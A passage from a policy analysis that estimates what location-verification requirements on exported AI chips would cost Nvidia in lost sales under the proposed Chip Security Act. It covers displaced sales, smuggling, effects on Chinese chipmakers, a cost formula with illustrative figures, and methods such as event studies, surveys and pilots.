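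Outside China too, a lost sale is a cost of a governance feature only if the sale would otherwise have gone through. If BIS refuses an order under the November 2026 licensing rule for Malaysia and four other countries, the lost sale is not a cost of location verification. Similarly, if some foreign neoclouds leave because Nvidia now requires its location software, those losses are not a cost of a later law. However, Nvidia adopted the requirement while Congress was threatening to pass the law, so the threat may be partly responsible for them.

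### When another buyer takes the chip

A displaced sale is one that a seller loses to one buyer but makes to another because supply is short. Nvidia's output depends on how much wafer supply, memory and packaging it can buy. As long as customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, losing one customer changes who gets the chips but not how many Nvidia sells.

The investment bank Jefferies thought the November 2026 rules on remote access might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because of the backlog of orders. They could both be right if Jefferies counted all the sales at risk and Kress counted only those that other customers would not replace.

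Kress's account was fairly specific, though she had an obvious reason to reassure investors. In early December, back in her job as chief financial officer, she said that cloud providers that had planned to serve Chinese customers were largely finding other demand, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls* gives a more cautious version of the same talk, in which some providers "could" redirect their capacity and Nvidia was still assessing the effects. It is reasonable to expect most of these sales to be displaced, but nobody has yet shown that they were.

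The argument fails when a chip suits only one market. In 2025, for example, Nvidia was left with H20s it had designed for China. If a Dutch neocloud refuses a standard chip, Nvidia can much more easily sell it to someone else.

It is also weaker for the H200. To get a licence for China, an exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay any US customer's order and that making the chips won't divert factory capacity from chips for US users. If that certification is true, no American company was waiting for those H200s, so a chip that Beijing refuses may have no immediate buyer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* claims that every chip sold to an adversary leaves one fewer for American firms. That can't be true of every chip if the certifications are accurate. But Nvidia could still use the same memory and factory capacity for newer products if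 it knew early enough that China wouldn't buy.

Shortages end, and a location requirement that costs almost nothing during one could become expensive in a slump, when buyers can be more selective and rivals have chips to spare. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, put Nvidia's purchase commitments at roughly $390 billion over the next four to five years. If demand fell below those commitments, each lost customer would leave Nvidia with components or finished chips that nobody else wanted. Kress considered the risk limited and had seen no sign of customers changing their plans.

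Even during a shortage, a displaced sale can cost the seller money. The new buyer may pay less, need credit or take months to prepare a data centre. The old buyer may also adapt its software to a rival's chips and not return when supply improves. A study that treats every displaced sale as costless would leave out these losses.

### Whether verified chips could win sales

Supporters of location checks expect them to increase exports by making the US government more willing to approve sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which help smugglers. It believes location verification would remove the need to choose.

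The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* describes "trusted trade", in which an exporter would use software to check where its chips were and would notify BIS if one turned up outside its authorised destination. An independent monitor could help settle disputes between the company and the government. Its author, Kit Conklin, says exporters would not have to sacrifice speed, scale or profitability, but he gives no estimate of the extra sales. He works for Exiger, a supply-chain risk company that might benefit from more monitoring.

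Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress made a more detailed proposal for conditional export controls, published by rebuilding.tech. He wanted to lower the limit on licence-free exports from 1,700 chips per company per year to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keep the higher limit for chips that BIS certified as highly secure. A chip could qualify if it had a function that was hard to tamper with and either let BIS verify the chip's location or made the chip much less useful in a forbidden place.

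Whether certification would gain the seller any sales depends on the baseline. It would allow up to 1,500 more chips per buyer each year than a limit of 200 for everyone, but no more than the existing limit of 1,700 already allows. Burga says the government could instead offer certified chips broader exemptions than any chip has now, which would give sellers a real gain. He would not offer them in China or Russia, because a government with enough resources might defeat the security features.

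He cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The major American cloud companies now advertise that they meet the standard, which shows that a security condition can become a selling point. But the encryption protected the customer's own data, while a location check mainly helps the US government, so customers would value it mostly for the easier licence.

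Huizenga's amendment would require the checks but would not guarantee looser export rules in return. Within 210 days of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to send Congress a report including "any recommendations" for more flexible rules on where chips with security mechanisms may go. Later reports would cover chips with stronger mechanisms. The Secretary could choose not to recommend any changes, and the clause would not require BIS to adopt any recommendation.

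The amendment's competitiveness waiver would also be hard to use. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. The Secretary would also have to show that other export-control powers had not dealt with foreign chips the law didn't cover, and give Congress detailed figures 30 days in advance. Foreign chipmakers might already have won the customers by the time those figures existed.

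There is no public sign that BIS has loosened its rules for any chip because it has a location function. BIS came closest in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide limits on chip exports that included a special authorisation for buyers who could verify their chips' location. The government never enforced the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, including its programme for approved data centres, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

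The November rules exempt some buyers in the five newly restricted countries, depending on who owns the data centre. Companies with headquarters in the United States can receive chips in those countries without a licence, subject to monthly reporting. The H200 policy also relaxed a control in return for conditions, mainly performance tests and customer screening. BIS is accepting comments on the November rules until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so sellers can still ask for an exemption based on location checks.

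Any relief from export controls would add few sales while chips are scarce. If Nvidia already sells everything it can make, permission to sell to another country mainly changes which customer gets the chips. An analyst who assumes that chips from lost sales go to other buyers during a shortage should also assume that gained sales take chips from other buyers.

### Whose losses to count

Nvidia's lost profit is the easiest loss to define, but it differs from the cost to the United States. If a customer switches from Nvidia to AMD, Nvidia's shareholders lose and AMD's gain. If a Chinese customer stops buying H200s, the US government also loses the 25% tariff on them. The tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their sale price. A company's accounts would show the tariff as an avoided expense, while a national estimate would count it as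 lost public revenue.

Lower profits might also reduce research spending. The effect would probably be small for Nvidia, since licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of its revenue even in the best quarter for those sales in 2026, but a smaller chipmaker that depended on one foreign market might have to cut projects. Companies pay for research out of the same income, so adding the lost research budget to the lost profit would count some of the money twice. A national estimate could separately include the benefits other companies would have gained from the cancelled research, though these are hard to measure.

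Some American companies gain when foreign buyers get fewer chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that unrestricted sales to China would raise chip prices for US companies and lower them for Chinese ones. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) says that US AI developers have faced shortages and compete with foreign buyers for supply. Selling chips abroad can also strengthen US developers' competitors, since by one count Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on US hardware. These are good reasons not to treat Nvidia's interests as those of the whole American AI industry.

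When BIS relaxed the H200 policy, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The sales give Nvidia income and may keep foreign developers using its software. But a customer can run a Chinese model on an Nvidia chip, so a lost chip sale doesn't necessarily mean a lost customer for American AI models.

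Buyers in allied countries bear costs that may not appear in any American company's accounts. Suppose a Dutch cloud company turns down Nvidia's chips because of the location software, and an American company buys them at the same price. Nvidia loses nothing, but the Dutch company may have to use slower chips or delay its data centre. A US budget estimate could reasonably omit this cost, but a diplomat trying to persuade the Netherlands to accept the checks would have to consider it.

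Effects on national security can't simply be added to these amounts because they have no market price. A feature may prevent a hostile military from getting computing power, or it may weaken American influence by driving customers elsewhere. Showing lost profit and security effects side by side would let readers decide how much profit an improvement in security is worth.

### Sales to smugglers

Smuggled chips bring Nvidia revenue because smuggling usually starts with a lawful sale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled into China in 2024. That is $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, which may include the smugglers' mark-up or the price of whole servers. If the chips were first sold for $25,000 each, Nvidia and its distributors would have received $3.5 billion.

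The true number could be much higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the chip research company SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that would be about a million chips. This is at the top of the range of other estimates, and it depends on SemiAnalysis's own data.

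Location checks are meant to stop sales of diverted chips, so a study should not count those lost sales as a cost of the policy. It should still report them separately, because a seller that would lose billions of dollars in revenue from diverted chips has a reason to oppose effective checks, even if no honest customer minds them. The loss could be small while other buyers are waiting for the same chips, but it would grow if demand weakened.

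The two kinds of lost customer are hard to tell apart in practice. A smuggler and a bank that wants to protect its data could both refuse the location software, and neither would have to give the real reason. A customer that rejects the software but accepts surprise inspections is probably not smuggling, while a new shell company that refuses both is more suspicious. If false alarms drive away honest customers, those lost sales count as a cost of the feature, even though enforcement caused them.

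Some smuggled sales might return as legal ones under a looser baseline. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites reporting that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling in the year after October 2022, when Nvidia could legally sell China the A800 and H800, slightly weakened versions of its best chips. Licensed H200s would probably reduce smuggling less because they are two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, which Chinese companies would still have a reason to smuggle.

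### Whether lost sales help Chinese chipmakers

Jensen Huang has long argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers compete. He said in April 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is plausible because a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to adapt its software to local chips, and its payments help local chipmakers improve those chips.

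The main counter-argument is that Chinese chipmakers' sales are limited by production capacity rather than demand. The CSIS paper made this case in March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). China makes no equivalent of the most advanced foreign chipmaking tools. This limits how quickly SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, can increase production. Sources told CSIS that only about 20% of SMIC's advanced chips worked, although the *Financial Times* had reported 40% for Huawei's AI chips. If Huawei already sells every chip SMIC can make for it, it can't immediately take a customer that Nvidia loses.

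This limit is real but has loosened. AI Frontiers estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would make 805,000 AI chips that year, well below Chinese demand. It cited analysts who expected production to fall in 2026 unless Huawei could import more high-bandwidth memory, a component under US export controls. Instead, Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, according to IDC's figures. Either Huawei found enough memory or the analysts underestimated its supplies.

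Huawei can also benefit from Nvidia's absence without selling more chips. With less competition, it can charge more, as it did when it raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, and spend the extra income on new factories and better software. A shortage of production capacity therefore delays the effect Huang describes but doesn't prevent it.

However, much of this investment would happen whatever Nvidia sold. CSIS reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. China had adopted that goal before Nvidia introduced its location software and before Congress took up the Chip Security Act. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports appear to serve it too.

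A location check would therefore give Chinese chipmakers little help beyond what they already get from US export controls and Beijing. It could matter more outside China, where Huawei has few customers and governments have not committed to Chinese chips. CSIS says US strategy depends on preventing both large-scale smuggling and a viable Chinese alternative to Nvidia. A check that reduced smuggling but persuaded several foreign governments to buy from Huawei would advance the first goal but set back the second.

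## How a feasibility study can put a number on these costs

A feasibility study can estimate lost profit using a company's revenue in a market, the chance that a feature causes a bad reaction there, and the share of sales the company would then lose. It also has to account for the profit margin and for chips that other buyers take instead. With mid-range assumptions, a location check would cost Nvidia about $380 million a year outside the United States and China. The estimate ranges from $2 million with low assumptions to $16.5 billion with high ones. That range is too wide to settle a policy argument, but the calculation helps identify which evidence would narrow it most.

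### The formula

For each market, the calculation is:

annual cost = R × p × s × (1 − d) × g − profit on sales gained

R is a year's baseline revenue from the chips a rule would cover. p is the chance that the feature causes an adverse reaction, such as an official warning or a decision by large buyers to look elsewhere. s is the share of sales the company loses if that happens, d is the share of those lost sales that other buyers replace, and g is the profit margin on the lost sales that nobody replaces.

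For example, if R is $100 billion, p is 20%, s is 5%, d is 50%, g is 70% and no sales are gained, the seller has a 20% chance of losing 5% of $100 billion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion in sales. Other buyers take half of those chips, so $500 million in sales remains lost. At a 70% margin, the seller loses $350 million in profit a year. With the same d and g, an expected loss of only about 0.003% of sales would reduce profit by as much as a $1 million engineering budget.

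Only reactions that the feature causes belong in p. If a government has a 50% chance of restricting American chips without a location function and a 60% chance of restricting chips with one, p is the difference, 10%.

The formula also leaves out customers who stay but demand a discount. They cost the seller their total spending multiplied by the discount, with no adjustment for the profit margin, because the whole discount comes out of profit. If customers who account for a tenth of a $100 billion market each got 1% off, the seller would lose another $100 million. The seller could probably refuse to give these discounts during a shortage.

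A study should calculate the loss in each scenario before averaging the results, because multiplying averages can be misleading when the inputs move together. Suppose a shortage and a slump are equally likely. In the shortage, an adverse reaction leads customers to refuse chips worth 2% of the seller's sales, and other buyers take 90% of those chips. In the slump, customers refuse 20%, and other buyers take only 10% of those. The seller therefore loses 0.2% of sales in the shortage and 18% in the slump, an average of 9.1%. Averaging the inputs first would give 11% refused and half of that resold, for a loss of only 5.5%.

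### Nvidia's sales outside the United States and China

Nvidia reported $36.1 billion of revenue from customers headquartered outside the United States in the quarter to July 2026, 38% of its total. At that rate, these sales come to about $145 billion a year. A baseline that assumes near-zero sales to China excludes the $7.9 billion from Chinese customers, which leaves $28.3 billion a quarter, or $113 billion a year. If data-centre products made up the same share of these sales as of Nvidia's total revenue, R would be about $105 billion.

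This figure is much less reliable than it looks, because $27 billion of the $28.3 billion came from customers based in Taiwan. Nvidia's direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so many of those chips presumably went to American-owned data centres. Revenue from Taiwanese customers also rose from $12 billion to $27 billion in a single quarter, while revenue from American customers fell slightly. A change in which companies placed the orders is a more likely explanation than a doubling of foreign demand.

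Nvidia's figures for the whole financial year to January 2026 would put revenue outside the United States and China at only $47 billion. The method can also miss relevant sales. When an American cloud company buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia counts it as a US customer, but the chips are exports that the Chip Security Act would cover.

Nvidia's gross margin is a reasonable guide to the profit lost with an order. It subtracts the cost of making products but not research or administration, and losing one order doesn't reduce Nvidia's research spending. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives the company's forecast for the next quarter as 71% to 72%. The operating margin, which also subtracts research and administration, was 67%.

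The table shows three illustrative cases with no sales gained. In the last column, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Annual cost if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, baseline revenue | $30 billion | $105 billion | $140 billion | $108 million to $504 million |
| p, chance of a reaction | 5% | 20% | 50% | $95 million to $945 million |
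| s, share of sales lost | 2% | 5% | 35% | $151 million to $2.6 billion |
| d, share displaced | 90% | 50% | 10% | $680 million to $76 million, falling as d rises |
| g, profit margin | 67% | 72% | 75% | $352 million to $394 million |
| **All inputs together** | **$2 million** | **$378 million** | **$16.5 billion** | |

The low value of R assumes that 25% of the Taiwanese revenue came from chips for foreign buyers. The high value applies the July quarter's proportions to the $130 billion of revenue that Nvidia forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027. The low value of s is based on the case of American cloud companies after 2013, and the high value on that of satellite makers after 1999. The values of p and d are assumptions.

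The share of sales lost, s, matters most, mainly because the satellite makers lost so much. If chip buyers would plausibly withdraw at most 10% of sales, the upper figure for s would fall from $2.6 billion to $756 million, and p would matter most instead. Research on the profit margin would add very little.

The high case is hard to believe for the next few years. It assumes Nvidia would lose $49 billion of annual sales if the reaction happens, which is nearly two million chips at $25,000 each. In early 2026, Huawei was shipping about 1.1 million chips a year. These were slower than Nvidia's and went mostly to Chinese customers, so most of the buyers leaving Nvidia would have to choose AMD or go without.

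A feasibility study needs to estimate displacement separately for each year, because the current shortage may end. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that $203 billion of Nvidia's purchase commitments fall due in the financial year to January 2028, which could make that year the riskiest.

China could add as much to the cost as all other markets combined if the baseline includes licensed sales there. Licensed sales of $2.4 billion a quarter would make R $9.6 billion a year. A government can block a whole market, so s could be 100%. Nvidia can't pass on the 25% tariff, so its margin might be about 50%. If p were 20% and d 50%, the cost would be $480 million a year, compared with $378 million for the other markets, which are much larger in total. If the baseline included no Chinese sales, the cost from China would be zero.

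New sales could offset these losses. In the middle case, the expected loss outside China is $1.05 billion of sales before displacement. An equal gain would cancel it, assuming that half of the gain also came at other buyers' expense. That gain is 42,000 chips at $25,000 each. If Washington adopted Tao Burga's proposed limits on licence-free exports, it would be enough for 28 companies to each buy the extra 1,500 certified chips allowed.

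Lost sales would exceed engineering costs under most of these assumptions. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. With the middle values of R, d and g, the most expensive version would cost as much in its first year as an expected loss of 0.036% of sales. A 1% chance of losing 4% of sales is a slightly larger expected loss, at 0.04%.

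### What share prices can show

An event study estimates how investors valued a piece of news by comparing a company's share price with what the wider market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The analyst calculates the share's usual drift (α) and sensitivity to the market (β) from several months of earlier prices. Multiplying the abnormal return by the company's market value gives the change in value that investors attributed to the news. The method needs accurate prices, the exact time when the news became public and a list of other events that could have moved the shares.

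Nvidia is too large for an event study to detect a modest cost. It bought back stock at an average of about $210 a share in the quarter to July 2026, which values the company at roughly $5 trillion. If investors valued a permanent loss of $378 million a year at 20 times that amount, Nvidia's value would fall by $7.6 billion, or 0.15%. Its shares can easily move 1% or 2% on an ordinary day. Valued the same way, the high case of $16.5 billion a year would reduce the share price by more than 6%, so an event study might help rule it out.

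Smaller companies with more at stake would give clearer results. IREN and Nebius shares rose about 9% after Nvidia announced its location-software requirement. An event study would subtract the usual effect of market movements from that raw change and compare the two companies with neoclouds that the requirement doesn't affect. Rivals' share prices could also help, since a rise would suggest that investors expected customers to switch.

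Other news is the main source of bias in this kind of study, and November 2026 had an especially large amount of it. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, the Commerce Department issued its new licensing rule on the 16th, and Nvidia published its results on the 17th. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), Nvidia reinstated Huang on the 23rd. It announced the software requirement a week later. Investors may also have expected the requirement, in which case the share price already reflected some of its effect.

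### Asking buyers and experts

A choice experiment asks buyers to choose between hypothetical offers. For example, a buyer might choose between a $25,000 chip with no location check, delivered in nine months, and the same chip at $24,000 with a location check, delivered in six months. The researcher varies the price, the delivery time, the governance feature and who holds the location data across many pairs of offers, then uses a statistical model to estimate how each one affects the choice. If adding a location check puts buyers off as much as a $500 price increase, the average buyer would need a $500 discount, or 2% of the $25,000 price, to accept it.

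The analyst can use the same answers to predict how many buyers would leave if the seller offered no discount. For customers who are free to choose, this gives p times s, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the two separately. The experiment can't be used to predict what a government will do to those customers.

The researcher would need to recruit people who decide on large orders and weight their answers by how much they buy. A single direct customer accounted for 16% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026, so a survey of several hundred small companies could miss most of the market. The researcher could also test how much of the objection comes from political language. Half the respondents could see the wording of the Chip Security Act, and the other half could see a description like that of Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill and said that "any chip that leaves the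 United States should be tagged", according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The main source of bias is that respondents lose nothing by refusing a hypothetical chip. Those who dislike regulation may also exaggerate in the hope of preventing it. Comparing respondents' answers with their companies' later orders would show how much to discount the answers.

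Structured expert forecasts are better suited to predicting government reactions. A panel might include former trade officials, specialists in Chinese policy, chip buyers and forecasters with good records. Each member would estimate the chance of a specific event under two policies. For example, they might estimate the chance that Malaysia's government would choose a non-American supplier for most of the chips in its AI cloud by the end of 2028 if the Commerce Department required ping-based verification there, and the chance if it required only audits. If the average answers were 14% and 10%, requiring pings would add four percentage points to p.

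The questions need clear deadlines and outcomes so that the organisers can score the forecasts and give more weight to accurate panellists. The organisers will only be able to score forecasts about the policy that the government adopts.

Many of the best-informed experts work for chipmakers, campaign groups or governments with a stake in the answer. Experts who compare a future in which Congress passes the law with one in which it doesn't may also assume that relations with China are worse in the first, and blame the law for the consequences. Comparing two mechanisms under the same law largely avoids this second bias.

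### Comparison cases and pilots

Earlier cases give a rough range for s, but a comparison within today's market would be more relevant. Nvidia's new requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States and apparently not to other foreign buyers, so an analyst could compare the two groups before and after it starts:

effect = change in neoclouds' orders − change in other foreign buyers' orders

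If the neoclouds ordered 10% more chips in 2027 while the other buyers ordered 14% more, the estimated effect would be a loss of four percentage points of order growth. The analyst would need several quarters of orders from before the announcement to check that both groups' orders had been growing at similar rates. The main source of bias is that other changes may affect the groups differently. For example, the new rules on remote access are likely to affect companies that rent out computing power more than a bank that uses its own chips.

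The study should analyse AI cloud companies that rely on Nvidia's money separately from other buyers. These companies may accept software they dislike, so their cooperation is weak evidence about independent buyers. By July 2026 Nvidia had committed to $36 billion of cloud service agreements with AI cloud companies that buy its hardware, and it held $99 billion of equity investments across its business network.

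A staged pilot would give the strongest evidence if organisers chose at random which customers received the feature first. They would record how many customers accepted it, changed the size of their orders, asked for discounts or needed technical help. Half the customers in a country could start with pings and the other half with audits, and the two groups would switch after a year. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would let the Commerce Secretary vary the mechanism by region and by party, so such a pilot looks legally possible.

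A pilot may have too few customers to detect modest losses, though severe ones are easier to detect. If 90% of customers would normally reorder, a pilot would need about 680 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%. It would need only about 60 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 70%.

A pilot would be biased if customers could volunteer for it, since those who mind the governance features least would be most likely to join. Even a randomised pilot would miss sales lost later, when customers who need several years to move their software to another chip finally switch. A foreign government that ignores a small trial might also object to a law covering every exported chip.

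### The Act's competitiveness assessment and waiver

Huizenga's text would require the Commerce Department to study the costs of chip security mechanisms, but it does not explicitly mention lost sales. The department's initial assessment must analyse the potential costs of "implementing" the mechanisms, which officials could interpret as engineering and administration alone. Later assessments must also consider whether stronger mechanisms would slow chips down or introduce vulnerabilities. However, the department must recommend mechanisms that are cost-effective and protect US technology leadership, and it would struggle to judge either without considering whether customers would still buy the chips.

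The text also requires the Secretary to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones. It doesn't specify any measures or require the department to publish the results. Comparing speed, price and supply would show whether Huawei was catching up, but not whether location checks were helping it. The assessment would still be useful for updating s, because better foreign chips make it easier for a distrustful customer to leave.

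Some losses would not count toward the competitiveness waiver, because it would require the Secretary to show that foreign chips outside the law were causing a problem. If foreign customers moved from Nvidia to AMD, or postponed their orders, the Secretary might have no such chips to cite.

The Secretary would also have to justify the waiver to Congress with a "detailed quantitative analysis", but the text has no threshold for an undue burden. The department could make the decision more predictable by setting one in advance, such as 1% of the gross profit on covered exports. With the middle values of R and g, that would be $756 million a year, twice the middle estimate of lost profit. A fall in exports would not justify a waiver by itself, because the department would need to show how much of the fall would have happened without the mechanism.

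The Secretary could respond to lost sales more easily by replacing pings with audits or attestations for a particular region or group of buyers, and Huizenga's text doesn't require a quantitative notice for that. A study that compares mechanisms market by market would therefore probably be more useful to the department than one that gives a single worldwide total.

The timetable limits which methods can inform the first rule. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the department's initial report would be due in late July 2027, the proposed regulations two months later and the final rule by the end of the year. That leaves time for expert forecasts and a choice experiment but not for a pilot covering a full cycle of orders. A pilot's results could still inform the assessment due after two years and the three annual assessments that follow.

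Nobody had published the final bill's text by 4 December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether it keeps these provisions. Huizenga offered his amendment to the House defence bill, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's bill already included the Chip Security Act. Kasanmascheff says the version the House passed had no comparable chip export provisions. The negotiators may therefore have started from the Senate's wording, which makes the June text an uncertain guide to the waiver in particular.

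### The data BIS would need

Under Huizenga's text, BIS could require companies to supply information for its record of exported chips. BIS could then count chips by location and user instead of by the headquarters of whoever ordered them, which would solve the biggest problem with R.

However, a record of exported chips contains nothing about orders that never happened. To estimate the other inputs, BIS would also need:

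- the intended country of use, type of buyer, chip model, quantity and price for each large quote, including those that didn't lead to a sale;
- the mechanism that the seller required and the reason the buyer gave for refusing, if it did;
- the supplier the buyer chose instead;
- any discount or change to the contract that the seller offered because of the mechanism;
- who bought the refused chips, when and at what price;
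- licence decisions and waiting times, so that an analyst can separate BIS's refusals from buyers' refusals.

BIS can require companies to provide the information it needs for its record, but that may not include prices or quotes that did not lead to a sale. BIS could instead run a mandatory survey, as it did for the space industry in 2012 and 2013. It should survey some buyers as well as sellers, because a salesperson may blame a location function for an order the company lost on price.

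Publishing the results would be difficult because one company dominates the market. Even a regional total might reveal how much a few customers bought from Nvidia. BIS could publish ranges and let independent researchers check the detailed figures under confidentiality agreements.

### What it costs to lower distrust

Some design choices could reduce p and s, and even a small reduction could cover their cost. In the middle case, each percentage point of p costs about $19 million a year, so an assurance programme costing $5 million a year would break even if it reduced p from 20% to just over 19.7%. But assurance would not win over a government that wanted to exclude American chips for other reasons.

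**Open code** lets customers check what a location program collects and whether it can change how the chip operates. Fleet Intelligence's code is open only for the part that runs on customers' servers. Customers also need a way to confirm that the program they install matches the published code. Opening the code means paying for documentation and for staff to deal with reported flaws. It also carries the risk that an attacker finds a flaw before Nvidia fixes it.

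Outside audits can cover the parts that a company won't publish. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to lead an independent review before Congress requires any controls in chips. NIST has the right expertise, but it is part of the US government, so its approval may not reassure a customer who distrusts Washington. A laboratory in the customer's own country might be more convincing. If several countries each wanted their own audit, the company would have to pay for all of them and reveal its security details to more people.

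**Customer-held controls** let the data-centre operator inspect each outgoing message, approve software updates or turn the location program off. They address the fear of a hidden kill switch most directly, but they weaken enforcement because a smuggler could also turn the program off. A chip that doesn't respond may not have been smuggled, since the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, as CSIS points out. If 2% of a million chips failed to respond and each follow-up cost $50, one round would cost $1 million, as much as CSIS's upper estimate for the firmware update.

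CSIS also proposes giving companies easier access to American technology if they volunteer for verification. This would probably cause less distrust than a requirement. But smugglers would have little reason to volunteer, so the government would still have to pay for inspections or other checks on everyone else.

### A reporting standard

A cost estimate should have separate lines for each feature and for each kind of cost. Combining location checks with kill switches would make the checks look more expensive than they are and the kill switches look cheaper. The same applies to combining the Chip Security Act with the other export-control bills in the defence package. For ping-based verification, a first version could look like this:

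| Cost line | Estimate | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Under $1 million, once | CSIS; excludes new hardware |
| Landmark servers | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | CSIS; 100 to 500 servers |
| Federal administration | $12 million over 2026–2031 | Congressional Budget Office; covers the whole Act |
| Company compliance | No estimate | CSIS lists audits, incident response and coordination between legal, engineering and sales teams |
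| Lost sales outside the United States and China | $378 million a year, with a range of $2 million to $16.5 billion | Illustrative inputs; Nvidia only |
| Lost sales in China | Zero, or $480 million a year | Zero if Nvidia sells no data-centre chips there; the higher figure assumes licensed sales at the October 2026 rate |
| Discounts | $105 million a year | Assumes 1% off for customers who account for a tenth of sales outside China |
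| Open code, audits and follow-up checks | No estimate | Depends on the design |
| Profit on sales gained | Zero | BIS has not promised looser rules in return |

The lost-sales figures in this table mix market-access costs with trust costs. A full study should separate them by asking whether the buyer was still free to choose. Each line should also give the year, the baseline and whose losses it counts. The study should state the assumptions behind its low and high estimates, so that a reader who doesn't believe 35% of customers' spending could disappear can replace that number and recalculate the total.

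The study should disclose who supplied each input and what they stand to gain. Eastland reports that Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against his earlier bill to give American buyers priority for AI chips. Companies that sell monitoring tools have the opposite interest. As a simple safeguard, the study could publish its result both with and without the interested parties' figures.
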